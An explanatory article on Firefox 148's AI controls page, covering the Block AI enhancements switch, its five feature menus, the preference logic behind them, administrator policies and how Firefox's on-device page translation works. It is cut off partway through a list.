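# What Firefox's AI controls cover: the five features in Firefox 148 and the Block AI enhancements switch

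## What the AI controls are and why Mozilla added them

Mozilla released version 148 of its Firefox desktop web browser on 24 February 2026. Mozilla's *148.0 Firefox Release* (2026) lists a new settings page, AI controls, where people can allow or block Firefox's AI features. The page has one switch that blocks all of them and a separate menu for each. Mozilla added the page ten weeks after many Firefox users had objected loudly to its plans for AI in the browser.

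To find the page, a user opens Settings and picks AI Controls on the left. The switch, Block AI enhancements, is at the top. Below it are menus for five features, which do the following according to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*:

- **Translations** put a web page into the reader's preferred language.
- **Alt text for PDF images** suggests a written description when someone adds an image to a PDF, for the benefit of readers who cannot see it.
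- **AI-enhanced tab groups** suggest a name for a group of tabs, and other open tabs that might belong in it.
- **Key points in link previews** are a few short points drawn from the start of a page, which the user can read before deciding whether to open the link.
- **AI chatbot in sidebar** opens a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot next to the page.

Each menu offers some or all of three states: Available (the feature is visible and the user can opt in), Enabled (the user has opted in) and Blocked (the feature is hidden and unusable). Turning on the switch blocks all five features, stops the pop-ups that promote them, and blocks any AI features Mozilla adds later. A user who wants only translation can turn on the switch and then unblock that feature. The page doesn't cover what Mozilla calls traditional machine learning, meaning systems that classify, rank or personalize.

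### Models, devices and preferences

A model is a program that learned its behavior from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A phone keyboard uses one to guess the next word. The model learned from a large amount of text that "birthday" often follows "happy." Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Generative AI models produce new content, such as text or images. A chatbot that drafts a reply to an email is generative, unlike a spam filter, which only sorts email into spam and non-spam. Both are AI in the broad sense. According to Mozilla's support page, some AI technologies, such as autocorrect, have been around for decades.

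Many users care as much about where a model runs as about what it does. Firefox downloads an on-device model once, and the text or image it works on stays on the computer. Using a model on a company's server means sending that text or image to the company. Of the five features, only the sidebar chatbot depends on models that run on other companies' servers.

Running AI features on the user's device requires smaller models. In Mozilla's *Experimenting with local alt text generation in Firefox Nightly*, the engineer Tarek Ziadé compared two models' captions for a photograph of people around a birthday cake. Firefox's model had 182 million parameters, and models of that kind can take up less than 200 megabytes of disk space and run in a couple of seconds on a laptop. Its caption was "A person is standing in front of a cake with candles." GPT-4o, a far larger OpenAI model that runs on servers,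 also mentioned the office setting and a smiling woman in the background. Ziadé acknowledged that Firefox's caption was less detailed, but argued that a short, accurate first draft is enough for someone who will edit the description anyway. The translation models are smaller still. A French-speaking user who visits an English page downloads about 20 megabytes for that language pair, after which translation works offline.

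The history of the AI controls often involves preferences, which are named internal settings in Firefox. Users can see hundreds of them by typing about:config into the address bar. This page is meant for less routine changes than the Settings menu, and Firefox shows a warning before opening it.

The other distinction is between opting in and opting out. A shop's newsletter is opt-in if it goes only to customers who tick a box, and opt-out if the box is already ticked and customers have to clear it. The distinction is less clear in software, because a company can show everyone a new button but run nothing until they click it. Much of the dispute between Mozilla and its users was about whether a feature like that counts as opt-in.

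### One feature at a time

Page translation came well before the other features. It reached all users with Mozilla's *118.0 Firefox Release* (2023) on 26 September 2023, and Mozilla promoted it as a private alternative to cloud services because the text never left the user's machine.

Mozilla then introduced the chatbot in stages, starting in June 2024 with Nightly, the early test version of Firefox. Users had to turn the feature on before they could see it (Mozilla, *Share your feedback on the AI services experiment in Nightly*, 2024). Firefox 130 brought the chatbot to the regular browser on 3 September, but only in Firefox Labs, a new settings page for experiments (Mozilla, *130.0 Firefox Release*, 2024). The same version added automatic descriptions for images in PDFs, also as an experiment, according to Mozilla's *Firefox 130 release information*. On 4 February 2025, Mozilla began gradually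 offering the chatbot to all users with Firefox 135 (Mozilla, *135.0 Firefox Release*, 2025), though they still had to choose a provider before it did anything.

Two more features arrived in the summer of 2025. Tab group suggestions came on 22 July with Mozilla's *141.0 Firefox Release* (2025). Windows Report's *Firefox 141 quietly arrives with AI-powered tab groups and more* noted that this time the feature was on by default, and people who did not want it had to turn it off in the General settings. Link previews came on 19 August with Mozilla's *142.0 Firefox Release* (2025). The AI-written key points were an optional part of the preview, and Mozilla at first limited previews to four English-language versions of Firefox on computers with more than three gigabytes of available memory.

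By the autumn of 2025 Firefox had five AI features, which had arrived over two years under different terms, and no single place to turn them off. Users could turn some off in Settings but had to use about:config for the rest. In November UbuntuHandbook's *How to Disable All the AI Features in Firefox Web Browser* (2025) listed twelve preferences to set to "false" one by one, with names such as browser.ml.chat.page.footerBadge and browser.tabs.groups.smart.userEnabled. Anyone with several Firefox profiles had to repeat the process in each or write a configuration file.

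The guides also disagreed with one another. Windows Report's *Firefox now lets you disable AI* listed nine preferences, only four of which were also on UbuntuHandbook's list, and said only that they would turn off most of the AI. The article covered a new way for IT administrators to turn off AI on all the computers they manage, but ordinary users got no equivalent. PC Gamer's *'We’ve heard from many who want nothing to do with AI'* later called the browser's settings pages "labyrinthine", and one Firefox user complained on Mozilla's forum about having to find another badly named preference after each update.

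### The backlash of December 2025

On 16 December 2025 Mozilla made Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, the general manager of Firefox, its chief executive. Enzor-DeMeo replaced Laura Chambers, the interim chief, who returned to the board. Bloomberg Law's *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025) observed that the new chief faced Google Chrome's dominance of the browser market and the upheaval caused by AI.

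In a first post as chief executive on the Mozilla blog, Enzor-DeMeo wrote that Firefox would "evolve into a modern AI browser". The post also said that AI "should always be a choice — something people can easily turn off", but this seems to have reassured few readers. There was no switch yet, and the post did not explain what an AI browser was. TechRadar's *Firefox responds to AI backlash by promising a 'kill switch'* attributed much of the backlash to that vagueness, which left people to imagine the worst.

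The reaction was fierce, and much of it came from people who had chosen Firefox because it differed from its competitors. Victor Tangermann's article *After Outcry, Firefox Promises “Kill Switch” That Turns Off All AI Features* quoted one user who said they had returned to Firefox a year earlier because it was the last browser free of AI, and another who begged Mozilla not to push its users toward alternatives. An open letter on Reddit criticized Mozilla more broadly. Its author wrote that Mozilla talked about agency and choice, but that the announcement hardly mentioned what users had asked for, and that the company habitually neglected basic features and ignored serious feedback. Rival browser makers took the opportunity to set themselves apart. The developers of Waterfox, a variant of Firefox, ruled out large language models (the kind behind chatbots) "full stop", according to TechSpot's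 *Firefox will add an AI "kill switch" after community pushback*.

Enzor-DeMeo replied on Reddit, "A real kill switch is coming in Q1 of 2026." The next day Jake Archibald, who leads Mozilla's relations with web developers, gave more detail in social media posts, which GamingOnLinux's *Firefox dev clarifies there will be an AI 'kill switch'* (2025) printed in full. He wrote that Firefox would get an option to disable every AI feature, and that all AI features would also be opt-in. Staff had been calling the option the AI kill switch among themselves, he said, but it would surely ship under a milder name.

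One user disputed that last promise, replying to Enzor-DeMeo that if a kill switch is the official way to avoid AI, then the features are opt-out and Mozilla should stop describing them otherwise. Archibald had already acknowledged that "opt-in" has grey areas, such as a new toolbar button. The user had a fair point about what people see, because tab group suggestions, for example, had been on by default since July. Mozilla's claim is more accurate for the chatbot, which connected to nothing until the user chose a provider. Archibald said the kill switch would remove all such things, including buttons, and never show them again, which is a much stricter promise than "opt-in" and easier for outsiders to check.

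### From announcement to release

Mozilla announced the controls on 2 February 2026, no longer calling them an "AI kill switch". In *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, the company said it had heard from many people "who want nothing to do with AI" and from others who wanted useful AI tools. The controls would let the first group use Firefox without AI while Mozilla kept building features for the second. The post did not mention the events of December. Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, described the page as a single place to block "current and future generative AI features", a phrase The Hacker News repeated in *Disable Generative AI Features* (2026). Mozilla added that a user's choices would survive updates, which addressed a common worry about settings changed in about:config.

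The AI controls appeared first in Nightly. In *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, Firefox product manager stef asked users whether the page was clear, whether the controls behaved as expected and whether anything was missing. By 4 February the controls were in Beta, the last test version before general release, which was less than three weeks away.

The thread drew well over a hundred replies. Some people were grateful, including one who had immediately blocked everything except translation. Others said they were leaving for LibreWolf, a variant of Firefox, regardless of the switch. The more practical criticism was about presentation. One tester objected to the confirmation message that appeared when they turned on the switch, calling it a "scare screen" of the kind big technology companies use to make people hesitate. Several disliked the word "block", which Mozilla kept, because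 they felt it implied that the features were harmful or that the user was being difficult.

Firefox 148 came out on 24 February, five weeks before the deadline Enzor-DeMeo had set on Reddit. Thurrott's *Firefox 148 Arrives with AI Kill Switch* treated the release as the delivery of the December promise and, like much of the press, kept using the old nickname "kill switch". Mozilla published a guide, *How to turn off AI features in Firefox*, which opened by criticizing other browsers for forcing AI on their users. It also invited people to question its staff on Reddit two days after the release.

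Six months later, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) gave a more personal account in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, calling the backlash "a gut punch" that was deserved. The features were optional, and Enzor-DeMeo had said so in interviews before taking the job, but had "still missed the message". One of the new chief executive's first decisions was therefore to build the switch, and Mozilla expedited the work after the announcement. Enzor-DeMeo attributes the hurry to the backlash and to personal annoyance at seeing AI pop up everywhere, but also concedes that hardly anyone went on to use the controls.

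This account leaves unclear when the idea began. Within days of the first blog post, Archibald said that staff already had a nickname for the kill switch, which suggests that they were discussing some form of it before users revolted. The word "expedited" also suggests this. Mozilla plausibly had an off switch planned already and gave it priority because of the anger in December. The timing is consistent with this, since Firefox had added five AI features over more than two years without a common off switch, then got one ten weeks after the blog post.

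## How the Block AI enhancements switch and the feature menus work

### Available, Enabled and Blocked

Some people who tried the AI controls in Nightly could not tell Available from Enabled. On Mozilla's forum, stef explained that an Available feature stays inactive until the user opts in. Firefox doesn't come with the on-device models, and downloads one only when someone first uses an Enabled feature. Blocking a feature deletes its model and clears the record that the user opted in.

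While tab group suggestions are Available, a user who creates a tab group sees a button for suggesting more tabs. Clicking it opens a consent screen, and the model downloads only if the user agrees. If they click "cancel", they return to the previous screen, and the button appears again the next time they create a group. Only blocking the feature removes the button. firefoxwebdevs, a Mozilla account mainly for web developers, described these screens to a skeptical Mastodon user in *AI Controls (formerly 'kill switch') are landing in today's Firefox Nightly*.

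The menus don't all offer the same choices. In Mozilla's source code from April 2026, the translation menu has no Enabled option, only Blocked and Available, and users can translate straight away when it is set to Available. The support page's definition of Available (the user sees the feature and can use it) fits translation better than stef's does. The chatbot's menu lists providers such as ChatGPT and Gemini in place of Enabled, and picking one turns the chatbot on.

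According to comments in Mozilla's code, when someone moves a feature from Enabled back to Available, Firefox resets the opt-in and uninstalls the model, just as it does when it blocks a feature. For features that need opting in, the practical difference between Available and Blocked is therefore what the user sees. An Available feature still has its buttons, and Mozilla can still promote it.

A new installation starts with the switch off and nothing blocked. Mozilla's automated test for the controls starts with none of the AI preferences set, and passes only if the switch is off and all five features are unblocked. TechSpot reported that in Firefox 148 "all AI features are disabled by default". Readers could easily mistake that for Blocked, but the wording is defensible if "disabled" means "not running", which is how stef described Available features. Anyone who doesn't want to see the features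 has to block them.

A feature may also be on or off by default, depending on how far Mozilla has rolled it out, according to a comment in Mozilla's April code.

Some users see fewer than five menus because Firefox hides the menu for any feature that can't work in their language or region. Mozilla's testers checked this in the 148 beta after a request from sopsal, in *Ensure enterprise policy and locale/region restrictions are respected for AI Controls settings*. In several non-English versions of Firefox, they found only the translation and chatbot menus, with those for link previews, PDF alt text and tab groups missing.

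### What happens when a user turns on the switch

Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, so outsiders can check what the switch does. In Mozilla's code from April 2026, two months after the release of Firefox 148, turning it on led to these steps:

1. Firefox opened a confirmation dialog and left the switch off in the meantime. The dialog listed the features and linked to the support page. Canceling it changed nothing.
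2. If the user confirmed, Firefox went through the features one at a time and set each one's own AI controls preference to "blocked". By then there were six, because Mozilla had added Smart Window, a browsing window with an AI assistant.
3. For each feature, Firefox also turned off the older preferences that made it work, and deleted any on-device models.
4. Firefox set a global preference, browser.ai.control.default, to "blocked".
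5. Firefox turned off a preference that lets extensions use the browser's own AI.

People had been changing the older preferences by hand. When a user blocks tab group suggestions, Firefox sets three of them to "false", including browser.tabs.groups.smart.userEnabled, which was on UbuntuHandbook's list of twelve. It then deletes the model that names groups and the model that compares tabs. When a user blocks translation, Firefox shuts down the translation engine and deletes every language file. If the deletion fails, Firefox logs an error and keeps translation blocked, so any leftover files can't bring the feature back.

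A tester asked whether the switch would delete data that the AI features had stored, such as a record of websites visited. The April code for translation, tab groups and link previews deletes models and changes preferences, but has no step to delete other data. This matters only if those features keep such data, which is unclear.

Users can check that a model is gone in the On-device AI tab of Firefox's Add-ons Manager, which another tester pointed out. Mozilla's *On-device AI models in Firefox* explains how to view and remove models, including those that extensions use. The AI controls page does not list downloaded models. firefoxwebdevs had asked colleagues for a display of them, presumably on that page, but there was no time to build it for Firefox 148.

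Firefox already had a preference that looked like a global switch, browser.ml.enable. In *browser.ml.enable doesn't control the control menu nor the sidebar's AI chatbot*, julienw reported to Mozilla's developers that setting it to "false" left the chatbot in the sidebar and the right-click menu, and added that people who don't want AI expect such a setting to cover everything. The new switch solves this by blocking each feature separately, including the chatbot, which has no on-device model to turn off.

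### Extensions that use Firefox's own AI

Extensions can use Firefox's system for running on-device models through a trial interface that Mozilla added in version 134. According to Mozilla's *WebExtensions AI API*, the interface is on by default in Nightly. In Beta and the regular browser, users have to set extensions.ml.enabled to "true". An extension also has to request the trialML permission.

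The switch sets extensions.ml.enabled to "false". According to a comment in Mozilla's code, extensions have no menu because the interface is still a trial. So on the AI controls page, a user can make an exception for translation while the switch is on, but not for an extension. The switch doesn't affect extensions that call outside AI services.

Turning the switch off sets the same preference to "true", whatever it was before. If the regular version of Firefox still started with the preference off, as Mozilla's documentation describes, turning the switch on and off again would give extensions more access than they had at the start. The risk is small because each extension still needs permission.

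### How Firefox decides which state a feature is in

Each feature has its own AI controls preference, such as browser.ai.control.translations. It can hold "available", "enabled" or "blocked", or it can have the value "default", which means that the user has made no choice for that feature. To decide what a menu should show, Mozilla's April 2026 code applies these rules in order:

1. If the feature's own preference is "blocked", the feature is Blocked.
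2. If its own preference is "default" and the global preference is "blocked", it is Blocked.
3. If the feature can't run for another reason, such as a company policy, it is Blocked.
4. If its own preference is "enabled", or its older preferences show that the user has opted in, it is Enabled.
5. Otherwise it is Available.

A feature's own preference overrides the global one, which applies only to features the user has not set individually. Mozilla's March 2026 test checks the main combinations using the usage statistics that Firefox records. If the global preference is "blocked" and nothing else is set, all five features count as blocked. If tab groups are also set to "enabled", only the other four count as blocked. If the global preference is "available" and translation is "blocked", only translation counts as blocked.

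The same rules apply to features that Mozilla adds after a user turns on the switch. The switch could not have set a new feature's preference, so that preference is "default". The global preference is still "blocked", so the feature starts out Blocked, without Mozilla having to ask the user again.

These rules apply only to the settings page, which can't stop a feature from running, so each feature's code has to check the preferences itself. According to a comment in Mozilla's code, translation checks only the older browser.translations.enable preference, not the global one. The switch works for existing features because it changes the global preference and also turns off feature preferences like this one. Mozilla's developers have to remember to add the check to any later feature.

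This also makes it risky to reproduce the switch's effects by hand in about:config. On the April code, setting browser.ai.control.default to "blocked" would make the translation menu show Blocked if the user had never changed it, but translation itself would probably keep working, and no models would be deleted. Setting the preference back to "available" by hand after using the switch wouldn't unblock the features, because each would still have its own "blocked" setting.

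### Turning the switch off again

The table shows what the April 2026 code does for one user of an English-language Firefox with no company policies. The user enables tab group suggestions and key points, turns on the switch, allows translation again, and then turns the switch off. The table omits PDF alt text because its state after a reset depends on Firefox's default preferences.

| What the user does | Switch | Translation | Tab groups | Key points | Chatbot |
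|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs Firefox | Off | Available | Available | Available | Available |
| Enables two features | Off | Available | Enabled | Enabled | Available |
| Turns on the switch and confirms | On | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Sets translation to Available | On | Available | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Turns off the switch | Off | Available | Available | Available | Available |

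Turning the switch off returns the user to where they started, before they opted in to tab groups and key points. Turning it on erased both opt-ins, because Mozilla's code writes "blocked" over each feature's earlier preference and keeps no copy, so Firefox can't restore them. The user has to opt in to both features again, and Firefox has to download their models again.

Allowing translation changed only that feature's preference, to "available", which overrides the global "blocked". The switch stayed on. When the user then turned off the switch, Firefox did not reset translation. The code resets only features that are not enabled, and it counts translation as enabled whenever people can use it, even though the translation menu has no "enabled" option. Any language files the user downloaded before turning off the switch therefore stay on the computer. Tab groups would also stay enabled if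 the user had enabled them while the switch was on.

Turning the switch on and then off erases earlier blocks as well as earlier opt-ins. If someone has blocked only tab group suggestions and tries the switch for a day, Firefox sets every feature that isn't enabled to Available when they turn it off, and the suggestions button comes back. This is arguably worse than losing an opt-in, because a person who loses an opt-in will be asked again, while this person already said no and might reasonably expect the block to stay.

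One tester in stef's thread thought the switch changed only the default for current and future features and left users' own settings alone. That is true of the global preference, but the switch also overwrites every individual choice when the user confirms. The tester's design would have let users restore their old choices, but someone who had enabled three features would have had to block each one separately, so Mozilla's version is safer for people who want no AI at all.

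### Pop-ups, buttons and updates

In its February announcement, Mozilla promised that the switch would stop "reminders" as well as pop-ups, for existing and upcoming features. Blocking a single feature does the same for that feature alone. Mozilla promises to stop notifications about it and remove its entry points (the buttons, menu items and prompts that lead to it).

Removing the entry points also removes some promotions. Mozilla's *Sidebar Chatbot Promo* describes a promotional card that appears in the chatbot's sidebar, just above the button for summarizing a page, so the card can't appear if the chatbot is Blocked. Other promotions could appear anywhere in the browser, and users depend on Mozilla to check the preferences before displaying these promotions.

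Blocking a feature also hides its main settings elsewhere in the Settings menu. The Tor Project, which makes a browser based on Firefox, reviewed this Mozilla change in *Review Mozilla 2012344*. Its developers were considering whether they could use the same mechanism to hide AI settings from all their users.

A few traces of AI features remain after blocking. From Firefox 150, people who open about:translations, the browser's built-in translation page, while translation is Blocked see a message about the AI controls. nordzilla's *Display Blocked by AI Controls Info Message in about:translations* describes the design, which includes an "Unblock" button that affects only translation. People have to go to that address on purpose, so the message is more an explanation than an advertisement. One user found the AI search engine Perplexity still on offer next to the address bar several days after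 turning on the switch. According to Mozilla's support page, the AI controls don't cover search engines because other companies run them.

Removing every entry point is inconvenient for people who use a feature only occasionally. A German user of Firefox 151 complained in stef's thread that they had to go through the settings and choose a provider again each time they wanted the chatbot. They asked for a sidebar icon that would stay in place and turn gray when the chatbot was off. Mozilla could hardly keep an icon for a Blocked feature without breaking its promise to everyone else. The user could leave the chatbot on and ignore its icon, but evidently wanted a middle option.

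Mozilla's promise that choices will survive updates is plausible given how Firefox stores them. They are preferences in the user's profile, the folder that holds bookmarks, history and settings, and an update replaces the program but leaves the profile in place. A value the user has set also overrides the default, so Mozilla can change a feature's default in a new version without unblocking it for people who blocked it. If Mozilla ever renames a preference, though, it will have to carry the old value over for the choice to survive.

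One user asked on Mastodon why Firefox had once turned AI preferences back on. firefoxwebdevs replied that about:config was never meant for user settings, which was why Mozilla had built a dedicated page. The reply didn't address the complaint about the past, but it amounted to a commitment that the new page would be more dependable.

Mozilla doesn't say in its announcement or on its support page whether these choices sync to a user's other devices. Someone who uses Firefox on several devices or profiles may need to check the AI controls on each one.

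### Objections to the dialog and the word "block"

The tester who called the confirmation dialog a "scare screen" also argued in stef's thread that people are unlikely to turn on the switch by accident, because they must first find the right page in Settings. The tester added that there is nothing to warn them about, since blocking AI isn't destructive. Another tester wanted Mozilla to block AI by default and show a confirmation, including information about privacy, to anyone who unblocked it.

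The switch deletes models and erases opt-ins, and turning it off doesn't restore them, so the argument that blocking isn't destructive is only partly right. Users can recover with a few clicks and some downloads, but a warning is reasonable. The dialog is also milder than one would expect from the complaint. In Mozilla's code, the confirm button is highlighted and already selected when the dialog opens, so pressing Enter goes ahead with the block. Designers who want to discourage a choice usually do the opposite. As of April, Mozilla had kept the dialog in the code.

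Some testers disliked the word "block" for reasons other than harshness. One thought it was too weak and suggested "uninstall" or "remove" after stef told them that blocking deletes the models. Another would have preferred turning off a switch called "enable AI enhancements" to turning on one called "block".

On Mastodon, firefoxwebdevs replied that Mozilla had chosen the word "block" deliberately. Software often leaves a disabled button on the screen in gray, whereas blocking a feature in Firefox removes the button. "Disable" would have hidden that difference. But "block" doesn't convey that the switch also sets a default for the future. The tester who had misread the switch proposed calling it "Default AI enhancement state", with a choice of Available or Blocked. That name is more precise, but it would probably mean less to someone who has just opened the page to get rid of AI.

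Several people also expected the individual menus to turn gray once the switch was on. One wrote that those who want nothing to do with AI need to know it is completely off, with "no loopholes". stef answered that Mozilla deliberately left the menus usable for people who want to block AI in general, including future features, but find translation useful. According to firefoxwebdevs, an early plan for the switch didn't let people block everything except one feature, and the person writing for the account had pushed for that option.

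Because the switch allows exceptions, a user who sees it turned on still has to check the list of menus to be certain that all AI is off.

### Policies for administrators

Companies and schools often manage Firefox on many computers at once. Their administrators do this with policies, which are settings that Firefox reads from a file or from the operating system. The AIControls policy corresponds directly to the AI controls page. It has a key for each feature and one called Default, which applies to every feature that the policy doesn't list separately. This example follows the format in Mozilla's *AIControls*:

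```json
{
  "policies": {
    "AIControls": {
      "Default": { "Value": "blocked", "Locked": true },
      "PDFAltText": { "Value": "available", "Locked": false }
    }
  }
}
```

Here an organization blocks AI in general but allows image descriptions in PDFs, perhaps because it has to publish accessible documents. "Locked" determines whether employees can change a setting. They can't turn off the general block, but each employee can choose whether to use the image descriptions.

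When an administrator locks a feature's setting, its menu still shows the correct state but doesn't respond to clicks. An unlocked setting is a default that the user can change. For link previews, when a user chooses Available, Firefox explicitly records that choice so that an administrator's unlocked "blocked" value can't override it.

In Mozilla's April code, the switch skips any feature that an administrator manages by policy, whether the user is blocking it or allowing it. If an employer locks translation as available, an employee who turns on the switch will still have translation.

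The policy works in Firefox 149.0.2 and later, and in Firefox ESR 153 and later. ESR is the extended support release, which many organizations use because its features change less often. The AI controls arrived in Firefox 148, so administrators briefly had no policy that matched the new page.

Before that, administrators had an older policy, which Mozilla's *GenerativeAI* describes. It has worked since Firefox 144 and ESR 140.4 and can turn off the chatbot, AI in link previews and tab group suggestions, individually or together. A single "Locked" setting covers all three, so an administrator can't lock one feature and leave another unlocked. Translation had a separate policy, TranslateEnabled, and PDF alt text had none.

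The missing coverage surprised some administrators when Firefox 148 came out. In the notes to Mozilla's *Policy templates for Firefox 148 and Firefox ESR 140.8*, the maintainer said it was deliberate. Extending GenerativeAI to the whole page would have turned off every existing AI or machine learning feature at organizations that already used the policy, and the maintainer wasn't sure they wanted that. The notes' workaround for PDF alt text was to lock two preferences by hand. Mozilla's testers had already found this gap in the 148 beta. With both older policies set to block everything they could, PDF alt text was the only feature still working.

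According to mkaply in *Introduce a new policy that maps directly to the AI controls*, the new policy takes precedence over both older ones and also controls the switch, which GenerativeAI never did. The developers first finished it for Firefox 151. Businesses complained that it had missed 149, and mkaply got approval to add it to 150 and to a minor update of 149.

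## Page translation

When someone opens a page in a foreign language that Firefox supports, a translation panel appears with the detected language and the reader's preferred language as the suggested target. Clicking "Translate" replaces the text of the whole page, and "Show original" brings the old text back. Readers can also highlight a passage and see its translation in a pop-up. According to Mozilla's help page, *Firefox Translations*, the feature works on pages behind a login but doesn't translate words inside images or videos. It may also work poorly on pages that mix languages.

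The panel opens automatically, but Firefox translates a page only when the reader clicks or has set it to always translate that language. Readers can stop the panel from opening, everywhere or for one language or site, without blocking translation.

### From the original page to the translated one

Firefox first identifies the page's language with CLD2, a language detector built into the browser, so this step needs no download. Mozilla's engineers tried another detector, fastText, but had trouble with its performance inside Firefox, according to Mozilla's *Contributing to Translations*.

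When the reader clicks Translate, Firefox downloads a model for the two languages if it doesn't already have one. The model comes from Remote Settings, a Mozilla service that also supplies the engine, the program that runs the models. Because these files are separate from the browser, Mozilla can improve a model without waiting for the next version of Firefox.

Each model translates in only one direction, so English to Spanish and Spanish to English use different models. For many language pairs, Firefox has no direct model and translates through English, the only language it uses as a bridge. Mozilla's *Overview* gives the example of translating a Spanish page into French, where Firefox uses one model to translate the Spanish into English and another to translate the English into French.

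Translating through English greatly reduces the number of models to train. Covering English and 50 other languages takes 100 models this way, compared with 2,550 for direct translation between every pair. But anything English doesn't express gets lost. Spanish and French both distinguish a familiar "you" from a polite one, but English doesn't, so the English text doesn't show which form the second model should use. Going through English also takes longer. In tests on an Android phone reported in Tether's *TranslatePsy-EuroNano*, which presents a competing set of small models, Firefox's models took about 300 milliseconds per sentence from Spanish to Italian, and under 200 for either Spanish to English or English to Italian.

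Once Firefox has a model, it breaks the page into small blocks, according to Mozilla's source code from September 2025. It skips computer code, mathematical formulas and anything the reader has typed into a text box, but translates some text that is usually hidden, such as image descriptions. It doesn't translate the labels of "submit" buttons, because changing them might alter what a form sends to the website.

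Firefox translates the blocks on the screen first, and can cancel requests it no longer needs if the reader scrolls away or switches tabs. The engineer Erik Nordin explained in Mozilla's *Firefox just got better for Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers on Android* that this avoids wasting time and energy on the rest of a long page. Firefox's older method of splitting text into sentences couldn't handle scripts that put no space between sentences, so Mozilla had to rework it to support Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

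The engine runs in a separate process from the web page. A page can't start a translation and can request more only after the browser has started one, which limits what a malicious page could do with the engine. Firefox replaces the original blocks of text with the translated ones, updating the page as often as every 25 milliseconds. It also translates text that appears later, such as newly loaded comments.

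Firefox keeps recent translations in memory so that reloading a page doesn't repeat all the work. It discards them after ten minutes without use. It also checks that it isn't translating its own output. According to a comment in the code, some models produce garbage when the text is already in the target language.

### Small models that imitate larger ones

Each translation model is a small neural network that learned by imitating a larger one. Mozilla's *Training efficient neural network models for Firefox Translations* (2022), by the engineer Evgeny Pavlov, describes the process. Engineers collect pairs of matching sentences in the two languages, mostly from public collections, and remove bad pairs. Film subtitles, for example, are often translated too loosely to learn from. Where pairs are scarce, the engineers create more by using a model to translate ordinary text in the opposite direction.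 They then train a large model, the teacher, on all these pairs.

The teacher is too slow for most laptops. So the engineers have it translate a lot of text and train a much smaller model, the student, on the results. Finally, they store each of the student's parameters in 8 bits instead of 32. Pavlov gave these figures for English to Portuguese:

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 798 MB | 17 MB |
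| Parameters | 192.75 million | 15.7 million |
| Time to translate the test text on one processor core | 631 seconds | 17.9 seconds |
| Quality (BLEU score) | 52.5 | 50.7 |

The student is 47 times smaller than the teacher, almost entirely because it has about a twelfth of the parameters and stores each in a quarter of the space. It lost less than two points on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. Unlike a chatbot's model, the student can't answer questions or follow instructions, which is partly why it can be so small.

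Mozilla's models have grown a little since then. Pavlov (2025), in *Machine Translation and data at Mozilla*, put their typical size at 20 to 35 megabytes, so the "few megabytes" on the help page is probably too low. Pavlov also had mixed results using large language models to write training examples, and called the method "not quite a silver bullet just yet". When asked to translate a phrase about the start of an HTML document, one model wrote HTML code instead.

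### How good the translations are

Pavlov reported that Firefox's models were within 1 to 5 percent of Google Translate on COMET, which uses a model trained on human judgments to rate translations. That is good for models this small, but the figure is Mozilla's own.

Tether's comparison is useful here because it comes from a competitor. It covered nine European languages and set Firefox against NLLB-200, a 600-million-parameter model from Meta. These are the average COMET scores, where higher is better:

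| Models | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.878 | 0.875 |
| NLLB-200 | 0.874 | 0.857 |
| Tether | 0.860 | 0.826 |

Tether had no reason to favor Firefox, whose models beat its own. Tether promoted its models for their small size. Its smallest models for all 18 translation directions took up 36 megabytes, compared with 633 for Firefox's. Firefox was also far faster than NLLB-200 on an ordinary processor, translating 88 sentences a second compared with 0.7, but NLLB-200 ran at full 32-bit precision in that test, so the gap partly reflects Tether's setup.

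Neither comparison is much of a guide to languages with less training material. Mozilla trains its models entirely on public data, and good examples are harder to find for Chinese, Japanese and Korean than for European languages. Nordin, who speaks none of the three, relied on volunteers and colleagues to check the results. One found a restaurant menu on which "stuffed mushrooms" had been translated as a plush toy, the kind of mistake that is easy to miss in an average score.

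### From Bergamot to more than 50 languages

Firefox's page translation came out of Bergamot, an EU-funded research project that ran from 2018 to 2021. Mozilla's partners were the universities of Edinburgh, Sheffield and Tartu, and Charles University in Prague. The project aimed to make translation work on ordinary computers, so that people would not have to send their text to a cloud service, as most did. Mozilla first offered the result as an extension. The built-in version reached Nightly by June 2023, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Translations and other innovations* (2023), a few months before its general release in Firefox 118.

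Page translation supported few languages at first. Castelluccio (2024), in *Training efficient and open source ML models for private translation in Firefox*, listed nine, including English. By August 2025, Pavlov counted 43. In July 2026, Mozilla's *Translate a webpage with Firefox* listed 52, including English and counting Simplified and Traditional Chinese separately.

Firefox 148 added translation to and from Traditional Chinese and into Vietnamese, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026). Firefox could already translate from Vietnamese. Each direction has its own model, so Mozilla can release one before the other is ready. Firefox 158 added Albanian, Belarusian and Filipino in October 2026, according to Releasebot's *Firefox Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Albanian was already on the July list, so the total is now at least 54 languages.

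### What leaves the computer

Firefox translates pages on the user's device, without sending their text anywhere. Mozilla contrasts this with Chrome and Edge, which send text to Google's or Microsoft's servers. Users who expect to be offline can install languages in Settings beforehand.

Firefox does contact Mozilla's servers to download translation models. A request for the Spanish-to-English model suggests that someone wants to read Spanish, but it doesn't identify the page. The help page has a misleading line about Firefox downloading "partial language files" as needed. In the Mozilla support forum thread *Question about translation packages to translate websites*, Mueller asked whether this meant that Firefox collected words from the page. One participant replied that Firefox uses only complete models, and another said that the text never leaves the device. The phrase was still on the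 help page in June 2026.

Firefox 148 also counts how often people block or reset translation. In *Make Translations UI States Reactive to Changes in Feature Enabledness*, nordzilla added these counts so that Mozilla could compare them with use of the main switch. Mozilla says it doesn't record which pages people translate.

The website may also learn the reader's preferred language, because Firefox writes the translation into the page itself, where the site's own scripts can read it. The Tor Project's *Audit the new local translation feature* raised this problem when translation appeared in a test version of Firefox 115. Tor's developers considered showing the translation in a separate window. The risk is small for most people, since browsers normally send websites their users' preferred languages anyway. It matters more for Tor's users, who often want to hide such details.

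### What blocking removes

Adding translation to the AI controls meant that every part of the feature had to disappear as soon as someone blocked it, even in tabs that were already open. Mozilla's testers confirmed in the 148 beta that blocking removes:

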